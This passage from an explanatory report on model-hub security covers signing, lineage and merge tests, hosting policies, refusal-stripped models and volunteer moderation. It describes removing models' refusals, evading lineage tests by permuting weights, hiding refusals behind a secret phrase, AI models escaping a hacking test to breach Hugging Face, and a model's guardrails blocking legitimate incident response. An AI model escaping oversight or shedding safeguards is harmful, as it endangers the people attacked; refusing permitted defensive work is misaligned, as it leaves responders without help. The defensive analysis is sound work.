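A cryptographic signature ties a file to the person or company that signed it. The signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone can use to check its signatures. To sign a model, a program hashes every file in it and signs a list of the hashes. The user's computer repeats the hashing and checks the signature. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, a successful check shows that a known identity signed the model and that nobody has altered it since.

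The tools for this are recent. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a program they had developed within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any format and size. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) followed in June with a common standard, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle were among the first hubs to build it in. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its catalogue.

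Signing had made less progress on Hugging Face when researchers last measured it. The site lets people sign each change to a repository with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), by Wenxin Jiang and colleagues, found that few did, so an attacker could pose as a legitimate maintainer. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site to tell them whether a signature was valid.

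If OpenAI had signed Privacy Filter and users had routinely checked signatures, the fake repository described earlier would have failed at once. Signing also helps after an account is hijacked, unless the attacker stole the key too. But a signature is no evidence of where the weights came from, because someone who copies another company's model can sign the copy with a valid signature.

The developer's signature also becomes useless once someone modifies the model, so it doesn't cover the quantized copies that many people run. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 paper about this gap, cites "reproducible builds" as a possible example for closing it. These let users compile a program from its published source and check that they get the same file as the one offered. Quantizing is often repeatable in the same way, so a suspicious user could start from the signed original, apply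 the same tool and settings, and compare hashes. Few people could do this with a fine-tune, because they would need the training data and would have to repeat the training run exactly.

### How modelDNA compares two models

A lineage test compares two models directly to check whether one descends from the other. It can work because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to the original's. Models trained independently from random starting points don't have similar weights, even if they share an architecture and give similar answers.

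Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 as a free tool for running such tests. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, but the tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes and finishes in about two minutes. It uses the index in a safetensors file to find each large table of weights, then fetches 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers, or about half a million numbers per table. It chooses the blocks with a fixed formula based on the table's role, layer and size, so it samples any two models with the same layout at the same positions.

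It makes four comparisons:

| What the tool compares | What the resemblance survives |
|---|---|
| How widely the weights are spread in each layer, from first to last | Fine-tuning and long further training |
| Short lists of scaling factors and offsets, read in full | Heavy further training |
| The sampled weights, number by number | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| The largest singular values, which summarise the structure of a table | Reordering or rotating the weights |

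For the number-by-number comparison, the tool treats each model's sample as an arrow with one coordinate per weight and computes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

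Other scores are harder to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the spread of weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the usual range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. modelDNA prints that range next to every score.

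The tool combines the four results into one probability. If it can't make one of the comparisons, it uses the average result for unrelated models, so a missing comparison never counts as a match. It names a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as suggestive.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 real models with well-documented origins and eight candidate parents. It picked the right parent for all 13 models they scored. It also made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs, although one pair reached 0.66, which the tool would have labeled suggestive. The researchers handled the other two models separately because they expected those to be hard to match. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had stretched a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA found no match for it, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that a model has no parent. The tool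 also checks only against the 37 base models in its database, unless the user supplies others.

### Taking a merge apart

Since a merge is a base model plus a scaled share of each parent's changes, an investigator who has the base and the likely parents can work backwards to the shares. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between each parent and the base at the sampled positions, and let y be the difference between the merge and the base. The task is to find numbers a and b that make

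y ≈ a·d₁ + b·d₂

Suppose the sample has only three positions. The first parent differs from the base by (2, 0, 1), the second by (0, 4, 1), and the merge by (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). Let a and b be the first and second parents' shares of the merge. Only the first parent differs from the base at the first position, so 2a = 1.2 and a = 0.6. Only the second parent differs at the second position, so 4b = 1.6 and b = 0.4. Both parents differ by 1 at the third position, and 0.6 + 0.4 gives the observed 1.0. The investigator can conclude that the merge is 60 percent the first parent and 40 percent the second. If the third number had been 1.5, no mixture of the two parents would have fitted all three positions, which would suggest a missing parent or further training after the merge.

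Real models have hundreds of thousands of positions and some noise, so modelDNA computes the shares that leave the smallest total squared error. It has to subtract the base first, because the raw weights of fine-tunes of the same base typically have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, and almost any mixture of them would fit about equally well. Their changes from the base usually point in very different directions and are much easier to separate.

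Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method against merges whose makers had published the recipe. Monarch-7B combined three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, which modelDNA estimated as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The proportions in NeuralPipe-7B varied from layer to layer, and modelDNA's estimates for the attention layers matched the published curve almost perfectly.

The tool still did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge. Adding a second candidate parent always improves the fit slightly, even when the model is an ordinary fine-tune of the first. The tool therefore classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30 percent of the error that the best single parent leaves. For Monarch-7B, the mixture removed only 22 percent, and ordinary fine-tunes reach about 25 percent by chance.

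The answer also depends on having the right candidates. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B and offered its grandparents, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which matched no step in any merge recipe. But when the candidates are known, decomposition gives a hub information it lacked when dealing with poisoned merges, namely whether the bad model went in and how much of it. The maker can then rebuild the merge without that model.

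### Which model came first

Distances and cosines are the same in both directions, so they can show that two models are related but not which is the parent. A company accused of copying could therefore claim that its accuser had copied from it. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) get around this in *Witness Overlap* by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

A simple example uses models with only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0), one child at (1, 0) and another child, the witness, at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the direction to the parent is (−1, 0) and the direction to the witness is (−1, 1). The cosine between these is 0.71, because the step from one child to the other includes the step back to the parent. The test computes this cosine from each of the two models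 in question and identifies the one with the lower cosine as the parent.

Li and colleagues tried the test on 176 language models from 16 families. The average cosine was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child. The test identified the parent 95.3 percent of the time with a single witness and 99.4 percent with every available witness. Most mistakes came when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when the two had changed in similar ways. The researchers took the correct answers from Hugging Face labels, so a few apparent mistakes could be labeling errors.

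The test was less accurate at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82 percent. An investigator also has to know already that the models belong to one family.

### Rebuilding the family tree

Ritch used distances between weights to group 117 models into trees and recovered 40 of 49 documented families exactly. A method that compared the models' answers recovered 19. Models from the same company often behave alike without sharing any weights, so comparing answers can group them wrongly. Ritch's trees don't show which model was derived from which, but comparing 1,000 models of eight billion weights with one another costs only about $30 in computing time, not counting downloads. At that rate, processing all 441,895 text-generation models on Hugging Face once would cost around $13,000, and checking each against a few hundred base models would add little.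 A hub would not need to download the models it already hosts.

Outsiders sometimes have to investigate a model that they can use but not download. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) relies on the probability that a model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning on a set of examples makes those examples more probable, and later descendants inherit some of the increase. If model A is the parent of model B, B should assign a higher probability than A to the examples from one task and about the same probability to the rest. If A is the grandparent, B's probabilities should be higher on two tasks. If A is a descendant of B, B's probabilities should be lower on at least one.

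The researchers built 25 small trees of seven or nine models and searched for the arrangement that best fitted all these comparisons. Their main method found the right parent for 74 percent of models when they had the actual training examples, and for 56 percent when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in a seven-model tree. The researchers also had to know which tasks the fine-tuners had used. The method is useful for auditing a contractor who delivers a model through a web service, but a hub that has the weights can do much better by comparing them. In the same trees, weight distances recovered every link, but did not show which model in each pair was the parent.

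### The cost of a false accusation

A lineage test that is almost always right can still produce many false accusations. Suppose a hub has 1 million models and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, have a hidden parent. A test that detects 95 percent of the hidden parents will correctly flag 9,500 models. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 990,000 models, it will produce 990 false accusations, or about one in eleven. If only 0.1 percent of the models had a hidden parent, false accusations would outnumber correct ones, 999 to 950.

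A perfect score on 107 unrelated pairs can't establish a false-alarm rate anywhere near as low as 0.1 percent, because a test that wrongly linked 2.8 percent of unrelated pairs would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes. Li and colleagues ran a larger check on an older test that compares models' answers. That test caught 146 of 160 real relationships and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, or 0.04 percent.

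That rate applies to each pair of models, so the chance of a false match would grow if a hub compared every upload with 37 base models. If the errors were independent, about 1.5 percent of models with no hidden parent would falsely match at least one base model. On the imaginary hub, that is about 15,000 models, more than the number that actually have a hidden parent.

An uploader who is wrongly accused of copying may lose their reputation, a customer or the model's page. Bin Adil and Aamir treat a false accusation as the worst mistake their tool can make, so they let it miss more parent models to avoid one. The tool reports only that the weights are "statistically consistent" with descent from a given model, and it never treats a blank parent field as a false claim. Nexus Mods has a similar concern about accusations made by people, and warns in its rules that staff may moderate public ones.

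A hub could reasonably use these tests to decide which models to look at, and leave the decision to a person. That is more practical here than with the backdoor detector, because a moderator had almost no way to resolve that detector's false alarms. Once a test suggests a parent model, a moderator can compare the two models in full, run a second test that uses different evidence, and ask the uploader for an explanation. Often the uploader will have forgotten to fill in the field.

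### Reflection-70B and deliberate evasion

Until now, volunteers have done most of this work, one dispute at a time. In September 2024, promoters of Reflection-70B presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users who couldn't reproduce its advertised results compared its weights with those of Meta's models, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that the comparison undermined the claims. Three months earlier, others had shown that Llama3-V was largely a copy of a Chinese model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models had attracted a lot of attention. Volunteers are unlikely to investigate an obscure model with a false label, so an automatic scan would add most in those cases.

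The people behind those models don't seem to have disguised the weights, but someone who tried could defeat many of the tests. They could rearrange a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but the numbers no longer line up with the parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that this defeats three of their four comparisons. The fourth should still find a resemblance, and the mismatch between the results would look suspicious. Ritch's distance is designed to ignore such rearrangements, but neither Ritch nor Li and colleagues tested their methods against deliberate tampering. Other researchers have broken model fingerprints that their inventors believed were robust.

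Heavy but legitimate processing can have the same effect. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B by cutting down a larger Llama model and training the result to imitate bigger ones. Ritch's distance between it and the larger model is almost the same as between unrelated models. Distillation copies no weights, so comparing weights cannot detect it. Lineage tests are therefore best at catching carelessness and lazy copying, which probably account for most of the missing labels.

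### What a known parent is good for

A model's lineage doesn't show what it does, since a harmless fine-tune and a model stripped of its safeguards can have the same parent. People who want an uncensored version of a particular model will search for it by name, so the uploader has little reason to hide the parent, and a lineage test would only confirm the parent listed on the model's page.

The family tree becomes more useful once somebody has found a fault. Ogawa and colleagues point out that weaknesses pass from parent to child but not from child to parent, and cite evidence that attacks written for a base model work better on its fine-tunes than attacks written for unrelated models. If a hub learns that a fine-tuner introduced a backdoor into one model, it can use the family tree to find that model's descendants, including those with blank labels, and warn their users. The hub would still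 have to test each descendant before removing it, because later training or merging may have weakened the backdoor.

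## What hosting platforms refuse to carry

To decide whether to host a model, a hub needs to know more than which model it was derived from. Mod platforms and model hubs both publish rules on what they won't carry, and the rules differ in what a moderator must find out before taking a file down.

| What triggers removal | Example | What the moderator must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nexus Mods' ban on US politics | What the file is about |
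| Stated purpose | Hugging Face's ban on content designed for breaking into computers | What the uploader made it for |
| Depicted person | Hugging Face's ban on sexual content without consent | Who appears in it and whether they agreed |
| Tested ability | Nexus Mods' limits on mods of child characters | What the file makes possible when someone runs it |

A hub can also wait until people misuse a model and then act. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, expect hubs to find a model's purpose easier to judge than its abilities or misuse, because a moderator can often infer purpose from the model's title and description. Judging abilities takes technical skill, and to learn of misuse, a hub has to watch what happens outside its site.

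### Nexus Mods' file rules

Some of Nexus Mods' rules depend only on subject. The site treats content about Nazi Germany and its wartime allies as inappropriate, along with content about present-day groups that share their ideology. Other rules depend on motive, so a mod that changes a character's race breaks them only if its author clearly means to divide the community or marginalise a group.

The rules on child characters depend on what a mod lets players do. The site counts a character as a child if it looks like one, even if it is a 200-year-old vampire in the story. Modders may improve such a character's appearance, but they may not let players remove clothes that the original game keeps on, or make the character available for romance. A moderator can check this by trying the mod, without guessing at anyone's motives. Modders also may not link to or hint at outside tools that get around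 these limits.

The site uses labels for material that some players merely prefer not to see. Authors must tag nudity and extreme violence as adult content, and players can block what they don't like. Hugging Face has a similar "Not For All Audiences" tag for models, described in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*. These labels help people who are browsing, but they don't protect someone whom a model's user wants to harm, and they make models that can be used for such harm easier to find.

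Nexus Mods' *Moderation Policy* sets out a scale of penalties. Staff can hide a file while they investigate it, which normally stops the uploader from editing the page. They may give a private warning for a minor offence. Formal warnings are public, and staff may combine them with limits on uploading, downloading or commenting. Repeated warnings can lead to a ban, though staff may ban someone immediately for gross misconduct. A banned user gets one appeal. Each person may have only one account, because offenders could otherwise avoid penalties by opening a new one.

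The site relies on users to report bad files because it receives too many uploads for staff to review each one. It warns that a file's presence doesn't mean anyone has approved it, and that uploaders can't defend a file by pointing to similar ones. User reporting suits content that annoys the people who come across it.

### The ban on US politics

On 28 September 2020, five weeks before a presidential election, Nexus Mods banned all mods about sociopolitical issues in the United States. PC Gamer's *Nexus Mods bans 'US political mods'* reported that users had complained on the site's *Fallout 4* forums about the loss of mods that added a pro-police flag or turned the game's raiders into Black Lives Matter or antifa rioters. The founder, Robin Scott, blamed most of the uploads on people hiding behind throwaway accounts, and wrote that staff had "neither the time, the care or the wish to moderate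 such things." The ban was to last at least until the next president took office, but the site later extended it indefinitely.

A rule against a whole subject lets a site decide quickly what to remove. In January 2025, players could download mods for the shooter *Marvel Rivals* that gave Captain America the head of Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Nexus Mods removed both on the same day, and also took down one of Barack Obama, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nexus Mods got death threats after removing Trump and Biden mods* (2025). The site didn't have to decide whether each mod was satire, flattery or an insult. It could also answer accusations of bias by pointing out that it had treated the presidents alike.

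However, the rule bans harmless jokes along with provocations, and it applies unevenly. A mod about a British prime minister can stay up with a "Real World Issues" tag if staff find it tasteful, while a similar mod about an American president can't. The ban didn't end the hostility either. Scott reported death threats from people who believed that the site had removed only the Trump mod. The ban did save moderators time and keep a quarrel off the site's pages, even though, as the site pointed out, players could find the mods elsewhere. A hub trying to keep an attack tool from criminals would fail if they could still get it elsewhere.

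Nexus Mods has had more trouble explaining removals that depend on motive. Bethesda's *Starfield* (2023) lets players choose their character's pronouns. Shortly after the game's release, the site took down a mod that removed this choice. It told 404 Media, in *Nexus Mods Says Good Riddance to Bigoted Starfield Mods*, that the removal was not a political statement, but that it stood for diversity and inclusion and that removing diversity did not promote a positive community. A year earlier, it had removed a mod that took the Pride flag out of a *Spider-Man* game and banned the modder.

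The site's current guidelines forbid removing pronouns when the author clearly means to be divisive or to marginalise a group. Someone who only wanted a shorter menu could upload an identical file, so staff have to infer the motive from the description, the author's history and any current dispute about the game. The statement about *Starfield* objected to what the mod did and made no claim about what the modder wanted. A rule against removing pronoun options for any reason would have been easier to apply, but by adopting it the site would have openly taken the side it said it wasn't taking.

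### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face had no policy on harmful models in 2022, when a machine learning researcher fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company's chief executive at first offered to leave the model online if the researcher added warnings and switched off the one-click demo. Staff later blocked it completely. The next year, the company expanded its rules and made consent their core value, both for the people whose identities a model represents and for the people who see its output (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023).

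The present policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 2026. The policy combines several triggers:

- The rule on hacking depends on purpose. It forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", in the wording that ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* preserves. It also forbids content that attempts to generate malicious code.
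- The rule on sexual content depends on the person shown. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* records a ban on sexual content that someone uses for harassment or creates without explicit consent, and on any involving minors.
- One clause depends on ability. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that a model "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* indexes this as a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply everywhere.

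The company can also restrict content outside the listed categories, case by case, which gives it room to act on almost anything.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, users can report a model with a button on its page, which opens a public discussion. This works for broken files or licence disputes, but a woman who discovers a model made to produce nude pictures of her would have to draw attention to it to complain this way.

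### One removal in October 2026

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, the model that Z.ai had delayed because of its hacking ability. The uploader had explicitly marketed this version for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still had another stripped GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In the uploader's own tests, this second version refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

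Hugging Face removed one such model but left up others that different developers were advertising for attacks. One was a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the one model.

If the company judges purpose by the label, that would explain why the uploader's second model survived, since its name doesn't mention attacks. The other openly advertised models don't fit that explanation, but perhaps nobody had reported them. Either way, an uploader who notices the pattern can keep a model online by giving it a less explicit name. The purpose rule would treat identical weights differently if one page promised break-ins and the other promised only a model without restrictions.

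In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as stripped, about one in 450 of the 2.9 million models on the site. A small team could read every description, but the descriptions would not settle whether the policy covers the models. Someone who removes a model's refusals may want it to write gory fiction or discuss drug doses, and may never have thought about hacking. If moderators read "designed" broadly enough to include every stripped model, they would in effect be enforcing a rule about what models can do, which the policy doesn't contain.

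GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, has dealt with the same ambiguity for longer. In 2021 it removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail software. Hacking groups were already using the flaws. But security researchers routinely publish such demonstrations once a fix is out, and many suspected that GitHub was protecting Microsoft, its owner. The policy that followed, *Active Malware or Exploits*, permits security tools that have both good and bad uses. GitHub restricts such a tool only in rare cases, when attackers are using the site itself to deliver it, and it usually does so by requiring a login.

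A model hub would gain little from copying that rule. Blocking a file can interrupt an attack that still has to download it, as the shutdown of fractureiser's server did, but a model that has already been downloaded keeps working without the hub.

GitHub's rule on fake media is more useful here. It forbids, among other things, projects designed for or encouraging sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists the evidence staff may weigh, including how a project is configured and marketed, which outside sites it links to, and what help its maintainers give users. Moderators who judged the October model this way would have had reason to look at the uploader's other pages too. They could still miss an uploader who doesn't disclose the purpose anywhere.

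### Singing presidents and celebrity models

In 2023 Hugging Face removed two models that could apparently imitate China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder gave two reasons for one of the removals: the underlying voice software's licence ruled out political purposes, and Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. But 404 Media found models on the site that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice, presumably also without his consent.

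It reported this a few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked the site, which made the difference look worse. Gorwa and Veale found that the company had published a redacted takedown request. After press coverage, it revealed more and said a rights holder had sent the request. They could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. Chinese authorities had sought the removal of similar models from GitHub in 2021, and many of those remained available in Europe.

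Nexus Mods avoided this problem with mods depicting presidents by also finding and removing the obvious counterparts. Hugging Face could have done the same, or left all the models up as satire. A rule about depicted people will look like favouritism if staff apply it only to the person named in a complaint.

The company has been slow to enforce its consent rule, even when a model's file name shows that it breaks the rule. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found re-uploads of models that Civitai had deleted when it banned models of real people. A moderator could find many of these by searching for famous names. But most people who appear in such images are not famous, so a moderator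 would not recognize their names.

### Models that a platform runs for its visitors

Hugging Face stores weights for download and also offers "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model without installing anything. The model runs on a server, so software can screen requests and results, as it does on Z.ai's own service. A platform can therefore run a model capable of producing forbidden images and still block those images before they reach visitors.

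Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) looked for such checks in *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the research organisation AI Forensics. In June they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 percent showed any check on outputs, and none checked the text or pictures that visitors sent in.

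The missing checks would matter less if the models themselves refused. The researchers tested nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces, asking each for a topless version of an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of the nine produced one. The requests were simple and used no tricks to get round safeguards, so the result reflects what an ordinary visitor could do.

They then set up image-editing Spaces to see what people asked for. The Spaces recorded each prompt and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The researchers used another model to sort the prompts and checked some of the results by hand. The model classed 73 percent as sexual, and 83 percent of those, or roughly 650, as attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a submitted picture. Nearly all the targets were women. About 50 requests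 concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable people, so blocking celebrities' names would have stopped very few.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard the 73 percent as a minimum, because nothing on their pages invited sexual requests. But it could be too high. They recorded no account details, and people who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again, so a few persistent visitors could have supplied many of the prompts. They also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The figure is a poor guide to Spaces in general, but it leaves little doubt that some visitors try to use an ordinary image editor to undress people.

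On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. It had already used the prototype to find Spaces on Hugging Face that could. The platform could use a similar program to find unsafe Spaces without waiting for complaints, then require their authors to add a filter.

Most of the few Spaces with output checks used a filter that blocks any sexually explicit picture. It makes mistakes because it can't detect whether the person shown agreed. Image-editing software can use better evidence because it has both the original and the edited picture. It could block edits that turn a clothed person into a naked one and still allow other adult images.

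Operators who run a model on a server can filter its output, but only if they choose to. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a company that runs stripped models, including a version of GLM-5.3, for customers who want answers that other services refuse. The company offers a moderation layer, but customers choose their own guardrails.

### Testing what an upload can do

A hub that offers weights for download can moderate them by what they can do only if it tests the files themselves. Image adapters are a good place to start, because uploaders can easily disguise them. Someone can train an adapter on photographs of a colleague, then give it a vague name and a few landscapes as sample pictures. A moderator testing that adapter may have no idea what to prompt it for.

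Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, developed a method that needs only the adapter and a compatible base model. If a word reaches a layer as a list of numbers z, the adapter's update BA changes the layer's output by BAz. The update can be broken down into input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a strength σ, and the size of the change is then

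|BAz|² = σ₁²(v₁·z)² + σ₂²(v₂·z)² + …

Suppose two directions have strengths 3 and 0.5, and z has length 1. A word along the first direction gives 9, and a word along the second gives 0.25. A word at right angles to both gives 0, which means the adapter doesn't respond to it. Training on many pictures of one person should affect the strongest directions most, so the words that line up with those directions are clues to who or what the adapter depicts.

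The program keeps the two strongest directions in each of the layers it examines. It looks for words and phrases that match them, and builds new words from fragments, since a name may not be in the model's vocabulary. It combines the best candidates into 48 prompts, then mixes and alters them for 100 rounds, favouring those that match best. It does all this three times. The search takes fairly little compute because the program makes no pictures at this stage.

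The program then makes five pictures from each prompt on a shortlist, with and without the adapter. Each pair starts from the same random seed so that chance differences don't distort the comparison. If the adapter's pictures for a prompt vary more than the base model's, the program drops that prompt. It then chooses a remaining prompt whose adapter pictures resemble those from the other prompts but differ from the base model's. A moderator can look at the chosen prompt's pictures and see what the adapter was probably for.

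Qiu and colleagues tested adapters of people and anime characters by measuring the distance between those pictures and the adapter's true subject, with 0 as a perfect match. The distance averaged 0.114, against 0.383 for the best rival that also started without a hint. In another test, the program had to accept the true subject and reject a different one, and it was right 98 percent of the time. For an adapter trained on a famous actor, the winning prompt contained both parts of the actor's name inside made-up words.

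Qiu and colleagues tested the method on only two families of image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The method searches for an adapter's main subject, so an uploader could try to hide a forbidden subject behind a more prominent harmless one, much as the poisoned adapters described earlier imitated a popular style. A moderator also can't tell from a picture of an unknown woman whether she agreed to the training. The hub would have to ask the uploader for proof, and could reasonably hold the adapter back until it arrived.

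Language models stripped of their refusals are easier to recognise. A hub could send a derivative and its base model the same 100 harmful requests. If the base refused 95 and the derivative refused 7, someone had removed most of the refusals, whatever the description claimed. An uploader could try to beat the test by training the model to refuse until the user typed a secret phrase, then sharing the phrase on another site.

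The test measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not how well it can carry them out. A small model may comply with a request for ransomware but produce code that doesn't run. To find the models that are useful for hacking, a hub would also have to test whether they can exploit flaws, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Running such large models is expensive, so the hub could reserve this second test for derivatives of the strongest base models. Lineage tests would help it identify these derivatives when uploaders had left the parent field blank.

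### The dispute over stripped models

A model stripped of its refusals gives an unskilled attacker something that used to take some expertise. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made the model much more compliant. Tools now exist to do this. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone was a different matter.

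How dangerous a derivative is depends on its base model. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's September assessment, in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 92 percent of the time. In reality, the model probably can't exploit some flaws no matter how many attempts it makes, and people who have updated their browsers are safe from most known flaws.

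In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hunter, a researcher at the US terrorism research centre NCITE, described how jarring it was to see a stripped model respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm. Hunter worried about what this might do to someone with nobody else to talk to. A model can encourage someone without any special technical ability, so a hub that tested only for hacking would miss this risk.

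Hunter also saw legitimate uses, such as police simulating possible terrorist attacks. Security researchers want models that will imitate an attacker. The developer of one tool for removing refusals, who regards them as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, had mixed feelings about it.

Hugging Face's own experience has become the best-known argument for access. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into the company's servers. Its security team tried to use a leading American model to investigate, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", the company wrote, as quoted in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The team instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse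 more than 17,000 logs, according to The Stack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued afterwards that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence (The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack*). The episode strongly supports the claim that defenders need open weights, but gives much less support to stripping models of their refusals. The news reports describe the model as Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 and don't suggest that anyone had removed its refusals. Having no outside provider screen the requests may have been enough. Defenders who need to reproduce an attack, and not just analyse one, have a better case for a stripped model.

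A hub could give those defenders access without offering the same files to everybody. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require people to accept terms and share contact details before downloading a model. The uploader of the two GLM-5.3 derivatives put conditions on the one that stayed up. But conditions set by an uploader may keep out nobody who is willing to click "accept". For derivatives that had shown real skill at attacks, the hub itself could check that applicants worked in security. People who wanted a small uncensored model for writing stories could still download it as they do now.

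## Volunteers, reputation and rewards

Vetting applicants takes paid staff, but players and modders do much of the policing on mod platforms without pay. How well that works depends on what they care about and what the site rewards.

### Unpaid work on mod sites

Nexus Mods appoints volunteers to moderate alongside its employees, and its policy counts both as staff. The site publishes its reasons for formal warnings and bans, so a modder who steals someone's work can lose other people's respect as well as the account. Users may not dispute a decision in public and must write to the company instead. They can also be penalized for a misleading complaint about a moderator. These rules spare volunteers some abuse, but make it harder for users to notice when a moderator keeps making the same mistake.

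Many other volunteers have no official role. Players report bad files, and people who assemble modpacks choose a few hundred mods from hundreds of thousands and can drop any that cause trouble. The group that analyzed the fractureiser malware in 2023 formed within a day. Reputation also keeps established modders honest, since they have years of work attached to one name.

### The *Cities: Skylines* mods

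*Cities: Skylines* is a city-building game from the studio Colossal Order. Many of its mods depend on Harmony, a shared library that lets them change the game's code while it runs. In 2021 a modder known as Chaos published a "redesigned" Harmony, then reworked versions of other popular mods that required it. *Valve bans Cities: Skylines modder*, by Macgregor, quotes a community moderator as saying that one of these mods showed fake error messages when it detected the original Harmony, which pushed players towards the new one.

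The volunteers behind Traffic Manager, one of the mods that Chaos had reworked, helped to expose malicious code in another of Chaos's mods, Network Extensions 3. Threatpost reports that players had complained of sluggish performance, so the makers of the affected mods investigated. They found that Network Extensions 3 compared each player's Steam ID with two lists, one mostly of modders and Colossal Order employees and the other of ordinary players. For anyone on either list, the mod changed road speeds to random low values, which made other people's mods look faulty. Some of the Traffic Manager team were on the lists, so the code interfered with their game when they tried to trace the bugs.

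In February 2022 the team marked every mod by Chaos as incompatible with its own, in a statement that Malwarebytes' *City: Skylines developers warn of rogue mod* (2022) reproduces. A moderator of the game's Reddit forum posted a warning, a list of the mods and instructions for removing them. Valve banned Chaos's account, Holy Water, which Chaos had opened after Valve banned an earlier one for publishing private information about other members of the community. Chaos then returned under a third account and claimed to be the victim of a hate campaign. Bans and public shame work much less well on someone willing to start again under a new name.

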